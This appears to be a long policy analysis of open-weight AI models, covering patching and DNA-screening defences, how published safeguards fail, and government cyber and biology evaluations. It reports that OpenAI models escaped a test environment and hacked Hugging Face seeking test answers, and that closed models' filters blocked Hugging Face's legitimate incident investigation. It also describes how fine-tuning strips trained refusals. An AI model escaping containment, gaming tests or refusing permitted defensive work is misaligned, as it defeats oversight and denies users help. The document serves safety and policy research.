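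The PHP result is less reassuring than the table suggests. Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, and within days of the announcement attackers were breaking into systems in several countries. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Blake, who works for the data-security company Cohesity, says attackers now use AI to turn a patch into a working attack within a day, down from four days five months earlier. If he is right, an organisation that takes the full 30 days is exposed for 29 of them, and a longer buffer doesn't help, because attackers already have models good enough to work out the flaw from a patch. If someone with an open model finds the next flaw first, defenders won't have two months to fix it before attackers know about it.

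### Helping defenders repair their systems

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Without any control over the model a criminal uses to write convincing fake emails, a company could still make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plant false documents among the real ones.

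Early access helps defenders no matter where the attacker's model runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved security teams use their models with fewer filters. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* describes a 48-hour attack in October 2026 on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool. Frontier models helped at first, until their safety filters blocked further help. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack and happened to be accepted during it. The article proposes a government emergency line that would give verified victims monitored access to unfiltered models for about 72 hours.

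Defenders keep this advantage only while their models are better than the attackers', so they have to repair their systems before an equivalent open model appears. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Is Changing Website Security. Here’s What SEO Teams Should Know*, the signatories want governments to fund protection for essential services and to get capable AI to defenders with few resources, starting with places such as hospitals and water utilities.

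Many of those defenders couldn't do much with a model alone. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, argues that schools, small clinics and rural utilities need human help, since they often have no security staff to install updates or run AI agents. She cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. Utilities that accept a coach may already be more motivated, but the difference is large.

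Faster patching also protects against attacks that use a model on private hardware, provided that people install the patches. Open models can help defenders find what to patch. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities, and a company can run them without sending its code to anyone. For attacks that succeed anyway, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

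### Screening DNA orders

A person running a capable model at home still needs biological material to carry out an attack, so screening orders for that material can stop an attack that no AI developer can see. Under the new US policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

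The screening rules bind only buyers who receive federal life-sciences funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can skip screening and save money. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the industry's voluntary system "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases suppliers check. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for a law requiring screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

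Laboratory machines that print DNA pose a problem similar to that of downloaded weights. The policy requires new machines to refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. But machines already in laboratories are exempt, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Gronvall also notes that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may have to adopt American standards.

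*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if this goal is met, up to a fifth of suppliers could remain open to an attacker, so the plan also depends on keeping attackers from finding out which ones.

### Identity checks, incident reports and liability

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could ask for "proof of humanity" when someone opens an account, which would make it harder to spread propaganda through thousands of automated accounts. Because the platform does the checking, the check applies wherever the model runs, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights never has to pass an AI developer's identity checks. A real person could still open an account and post whatever a model writes.

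Incident reporting works only partly for open models, because nobody monitors what runs on a private machine. Victims can report an attack without knowing whether AI was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor want mandatory reporting of harmful events, partly because the AI Incident Database relies on news stories and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. The most useful reports would probably come from victims and suppliers who notice a suspicious order.

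Liability is most useful against deployers, the organisations that use a model in a product or service. If a company gives customers harmful advice through an open model, the customers know whom to sue, even if the model runs on the company's own servers. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Liability does little about criminals who run a model at home, because their victims may never identify them. The criminal penalties that Bernardi and colleagues propose could deter some of these people, but the police would still have to find offenders.

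### When defenders are too slow

Many of these measures are open to Papadatos's objection that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be slow to act even when a danger is well known, since it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after people widely understood the harm. AI progress gives institutions much less time. A model may also become more dangerous after its release, if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes it a better hacker, and society may then have no time to prepare.

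For some harms, stopping almost every attack isn't enough. Suppose that defences stop 99% of attacks and that there are 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With ransomware, that would be a very good result, because one victim would have to recover instead of 100. With a pathogen that spreads around the world, one successful attack could be a catastrophe. Toner's list of preparations includes broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. These could all limit the damage, but nobody can promise that they would contain a new disease at a price governments will pay. Toner herself says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances."

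Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from an AI system that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend promoting open releases to increase competition and help defenders, but they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain.

Kapoor and Narayanan respond that denying access can fail all at once. A leak or a cheaper training method could make a dangerous model available to everyone, and a country that had relied on keeping it secret would have built no other defences. The damage would be greater, they write, "when the dam eventually breaks". Vaccines and stronger hospitals would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if the threat from AI turned out to be small.

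This is a strong argument against relying on denying access alone, but a much weaker one against withholding a few models while people build defences. Toner observes that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own position.

The defences are also hard to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. The new DNA policy, for example, depends on NIST, the US standards agency, to write the standards and test the screeners, but only "subject to the availability of funding". A government that let dangerous models spread and then didn't fund the defences would be just as unprepared as one that had tried to deny access and failed.

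## Whether safeguards survive publication

Society would need fewer outside defences if a model's safeguards still worked after its developer published the weights. So far, developers have achieved this only partly. Filters and account checks offer no protection when someone runs the model without them, and further training can remove the refusals a model has learned. The most durable protection researchers have found is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but they have demonstrated it mainly for biology and in small models. It will probably work much less well for hacking.

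### What a downloaded copy keeps

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said its safeguards included systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Screening and monitoring depend on software outside the model, so when Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, the download included, of these safeguards, only the trained refusals.

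Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers then tested those refusals and weakened them, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is easy to believe because OpenAI got a similar result with its own model, gpt-oss. After further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests stayed about as high.

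Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the abilities they block. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken its refusals without noticing. People who want a model without refusals rarely have to make one. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

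| Protection | What it consists of | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and monitoring | Staff and software at the developer's service | Missing from every downloaded copy |
| Filters | Separate software that screens requests and answers | Work only for people who choose to run them |
| Trained refusals | Behaviour stored in the weights | Last until someone trains them away |
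| Missing knowledge | Facts the model never learned | Lasts until someone teaches the model those facts or gives it a text that contains them |

Filters are still worth publishing alongside a model. They help honest businesses avoid accidents, and they deter misuse by people with little skill or patience. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offer such filters, and The Next Web reports that Mistral has released one called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

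### Training a model to resist tampering

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. Some simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model, a method called "unlearning". The aim is to make restoring a dangerous ability nearly as expensive as training a new model.

Researchers often measure resistance in steps, each being one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of models, even the best safeguards lasted only several hundred steps. Models whose safeguards lasted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning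 also turned out to hide knowledge more than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite a test in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods.

One reason for the gap is that inventors tend to train against a narrow range of attacks, while outsiders can try others. Researchers also used different attacks and measurements, which made their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes itself as the first benchmark for tamper resistance, tests 21 open models against the same nine attacks. A shared test makes exaggerated claims easier to spot, though a model that withstands all nine attacks could still fail against a different one.

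The newer *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method meant to stop a model from learning a chosen ability later, even from new data, while leaving it useful for everything else. If that worked, it would protect against much more than the loss of refusals. Given how earlier methods fared, outsiders should try to break this one before any developer relies on it.

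### Leaving dangerous biology out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

The researchers sorted the documents in two stages. A word search cleared about 92% of them because they contained too few terms from a list of suspicious ones. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. The strictest version skipped this second stage and discarded everything the word search had flagged, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. Even with the second stage, sorting used less than 1% as much computing as training the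 model.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Guessing at random would get a quarter of the questions right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

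They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

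This attack was still small compared with the original training, using about 0.06% as much text and taking 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $136. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably afford thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make even though that material is fairly harmless.

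Data is a better barrier than computing power, but it may not last, because once someone has assembled a dataset, others can copy it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning* also cites 2026 research suggesting that even a well-guarded model's answers can help bring out harmful abilities in another model. If so, attackers may need fewer experts as the available models improve.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a web search can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. But a novice who finds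 a scientific paper may not understand it, and a model that explains it could still help. It is less clear how well a filtered model would search. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, but know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

This weakness has a benefit, because a vaccine laboratory could give its own papers to a filtered model. The model would still be of some use to biologists, even though it would know less biology than an unfiltered one.

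### Whether filtering works in larger models

The models in that experiment were very small. Kimi K3 uses 15 times as many parameters for each token, and the researchers didn't try to match even the best models of that size. Casper and colleagues warn that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered facts. A model clever enough to do most jobs might work out some of what its developer removed from the training data. It might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that any filter misses.

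Research from 2026 is more encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering training data reduced ability in the unwanted subject more for larger models than for smaller ones. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend would have to continue to much larger models to be reassuring about K3. The paper also cites evidence that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. It extends this work to protein models by measuring the computing needed to recover what filtering removed.

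Evo 2 is a biological model whose developers left some viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. This shows that someone who has the missing data can restore at least part of what the model lacks. Whether the filtering failed completely is unclear, because nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without it.

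Filtering also had no visible effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. OpenAI reused filters meant to remove hazardous material, which roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, and compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. Halving the text on a subject is much weaker than removing it, because the model still sees plenty. The two models also differed in other ways. The result is a reason not to trust a developer's claim that it "filtered its data" unless the developer says how much it removed and what difference that made.

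Removing whole documents can also discard useful text, since a mostly harmless document may contain one dangerous passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead. It reports that most frontier developers already use some basic filtering. More precise filters would let them filter more strictly while losing less useful text.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

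Before releasing a model, a developer can try the most worrying changes that others might make to it, though it can't anticipate them all. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Its paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker who has technical experts, good equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch.

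According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to what it calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also wanted to know whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

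OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It trained the biology version on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. It trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which contestants look for flaws placed deliberately in computer systems.

In biology, the model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

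The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in either area.

The test is good evidence that an attacker with similar methods and money could not, at that time, have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than the models people already had. The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because those models would likely have scored higher if OpenAI had given them the same harmful training.

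But a better attack might succeed where one has failed. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was limited and its agent software was simple. It didn't try giving the model the documents it had filtered out. Its tests also measured steps that might matter in an attack, not whether anyone could carry out a real one.

Further training can add a lot of ability to a published model. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and scaled up only the later stages of training. By Z.ai's own figures, its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On a similar test called ExploitGym, it completed 105 tasks within a fixed budget, up from 29. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computing power, but a test that gave GLM-5.2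 only a little extra training would probably have missed most of this improvement.

OpenAI expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and releasing them safely would then probably require new methods. A model that can do most jobs would be much more likely than gpt-oss to reach that level.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as toxicity. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to attack, possibly because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

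Hacking requires some precise facts, but it also requires an understanding of how software works, which a model learns from the same code and manuals that teach it to program. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Casper and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive work.

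Most of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's test came from wasting time on slow commands, struggling with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. They had little to do with a lack of security knowledge. A developer has to fix these same faults to make a model useful for programming or long office tasks, so improving a model's general skills will tend to make it better at hacking, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

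Something like this seems to have happened with GLM-5.3. Z.ai concentrated on long tasks and programming, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to the model card, hacking ability grew faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai hasn't separated the effects of general training from those of any security exercises, so the cause isn't certain. But the gains came after the base model's original training, so filtering the text used in that training could not have removed whatever the later training taught.

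A model that can search the web also doesn't need to remember every known flaw, since much of that information is public. In OpenAI's test, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. But OpenAI had blocked websites with solutions to the puzzles, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Searching is probably more useful against a well-documented flaw that someone has failed to repair.

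Developers might instead confine a dangerous ability to one part of a model and leave that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have done this only at small scale. For hacking, developers would still have to separate the skill of attacking programs from the skill of writing and repairing them, which is also the problem with filtering.

### What open developers report

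Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards for ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, though two of these gave it no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model through further training. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a method for tracing copies of the model. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't check unreported safeguards.

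Z.ai has changed its approach since then. Its GLM-4.5 documents mentioned none of these measures, and The Next Web reports that it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. But it is on record as having delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation and "hardening". A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't fully independent.

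That framework, published in November 2026, calls worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open release. Most open developers did not meet this standard in 2025. Anthropic was able to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals, which suggests that two weeks of hardening did not make them durable. Z.ai's licence also requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.ai safety review, ilsoftware.it reports. This requirement does not cover private copies.

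Casper and colleagues think companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. The work is expensive, and enough further training can undo any safeguard. Some developers also use licences or technical barriers that hinder good-faith safety tests by outside researchers.

Developers also have to do the filtering before training begins, so if a test finds a dangerous ability in the finished model, they may have to choose between withholding the weights and paying to retrain the model.

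## How much harm open weights add in cyber attack and biology

The added risk of publishing a model's weights looks different in hacking and in biology. The best open models can now sometimes complete a long simulated attack on a weakly defended network, but the best-documented real attacks of 2026 used closed models. In biology, leading models beat specialists on written tests but gave novices little measurable help in the largest public laboratory trial.

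### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is AISI's first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models, based on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight require more than ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI then found the earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases.

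The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses built in. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
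|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months, because on the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best closed model at hacking when it was released. AISI gives tests on simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

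The lag could grow again. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both models solved every time. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro.

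### Kimi K3 on the same network

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder puts the average of the leading US models at 76.2%. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it for none. K3 made only 41 attempts, so its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

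On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

With a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually. If each run has an independent 10% chance, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeating the attack would be harder on a real network, because the simulated one has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. After the first few failed runs, a company might notice the attack and shut the intruder out. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended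 business networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

The testers switched off the filters around the US models to measure their full ability. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A strong closed model that refuses may be less useful than K3 to a criminal without special access, so the difference in scores overstates how much that person loses by using an open model.

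K3's overall rating is uncertain because UK AISI and CAISI based it on ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate test, in which the company ran K3 on its own machines. K3 was strong on tasks with a clearly defined goal, including some browser attacks, and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

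Open models have probably improved since then. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, which would mean K3's result was out of date within weeks. The claim still needs an independent check, but it is easier to believe because Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 almost exactly matches what the two governments measured.

NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak and hijack than other open models from China. Hijacking means planting instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. This resistance protects a business that uses GLM-5.2 from outsiders who want to turn its agent against it, but it does little to restrain an attacker who runs the model privately.

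### Attacks outside the laboratory

The most detailed recent public account of criminals and spies using AI comes from Anthropic, a closed developer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

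These attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. At least one paid nothing, working for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim. Because people like this already have capable models, an open release adds less to what they can do than a comparison with no AI would suggest. But GLM-5.2 now matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, so similar groups could plausibly run some of these campaigns on an open model, without an account that a provider could close.

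How much attackers would gain from switching to an open model depends partly on how well bans work. Suppose Anthropic bans an operator once a month and the operator needs three days to get back in. A private copy of an open model would give them 30 working days a month instead of 27, or 11% more, but the model would be several months behind. Bans alone are therefore a fairly weak reason to switch. If attackers did switch, defenders would lose evidence about them as well as the ability to ban them, because nobody collects evidence from a private copy.

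Anthropic sees only its own service, so its report can't show how often attackers use open models. It does describe one harmful system that runs on a local model, a surveillance platform that a consultant used Claude to build for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and produce dossiers on people without a court order. Its language model runs on the agency's own machines and is probably open-weight. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design but didn't affect the finished platform.

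Even a victim with good records may be unable to tell what kind of model was used in the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed its July break-in, it had more than 17,000 recorded events and still didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. A short list of confirmed attacks with open models would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

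### Hugging Face's defence

The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on open weights. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and were looking for the answers to the test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). OpenAI (2026) says it is working with the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models did, and with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of their behaviour. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a skilled person weeks.

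Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an open model to investigate a cyber attack. It wanted AI agents to read the attacker's log, work out what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. The closed models it tried first blocked the log because their filters couldn't tell an investigator's request full of attack commands from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log didn't have to leave the company.

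Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses language models, detected the break-in, and GLM-5.2 then helped the company understand it and clean up. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this despite being months behind the best closed models. This kind of help can reduce the damage from an attack, but it doesn't keep intruders out.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is easier for Hugging Face, which has AI servers and specialists, than for a small business with neither. How much protection open models add across the economy depends on how many other victims have had their investigations blocked, which nobody knows.

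### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model can make up for a lack of laboratory expertise. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

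Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. The researchers used a stand-in for a dangerous virus, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

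Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of people completed the step with AI than without it.

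Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

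The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work was much harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect.

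The participants' records help explain why the benefit was modest. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

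The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reasonable guide to what the open models of late 2025 could do for a novice, although it used closed models. The models' safety filters were switched off, which makes them roughly equivalent to open models with their safeguards removed. One of them was OpenAI's o3, and when OpenAI deliberately trained its open model gpt-oss to be dangerous, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on external biology tests.

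The trial can't show what Kimi K3 or its successors could do, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Even if a model made the laboratory work much easier, an attacker would still face those obstacles.

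### Biology tests in 2026

In April 2026 the non-profit SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the filters off. On its test of practical virology, the model scored 52%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. It also beat all the specialists on tests of molecular biology and of work with dangerous pathogens. GPT-5.5 is closed, but The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind it in biology and hacking. Open models are therefore probably at or near the level of human specialists on such tests.

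A higher score on a written biology test is evidence that a model knows more, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge a novice in the laboratory will get from it. Models were already outperforming specialists on such tests when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, and the novices still gained little. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask.

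People with training may benefit more than novices. SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found that it usually withheld practical details on dangerous topics. They thought this would make it less useful to novices, but that its broad advice might still help experienced people choose a line of research. Some of its refusals also contained part of the answer. Closed models already give some dangerous help, so an open model adds slightly less.

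GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* examines language models used with open-weight biological design models. An AI agent can operate these design tools for someone who couldn't use them alone, and lets an expert try far more designs. It may also help people undo the tools' safeguards, such as leaving dangerous data out of training. Testing a language model by itself would miss these dangers. Combining models also makes it harder to tell which release added the risk, since someone could use a closed language model to retrain an open biological one.

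### What Anthropic found by monitoring Claude

Anthropic's misuse report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and it presents the cases as evidence of what people actually try to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but can't show that anyone would use that capability for weapons. In Anthropic's report, that caveat applies to laboratory evaluations of models, not to the five cases.

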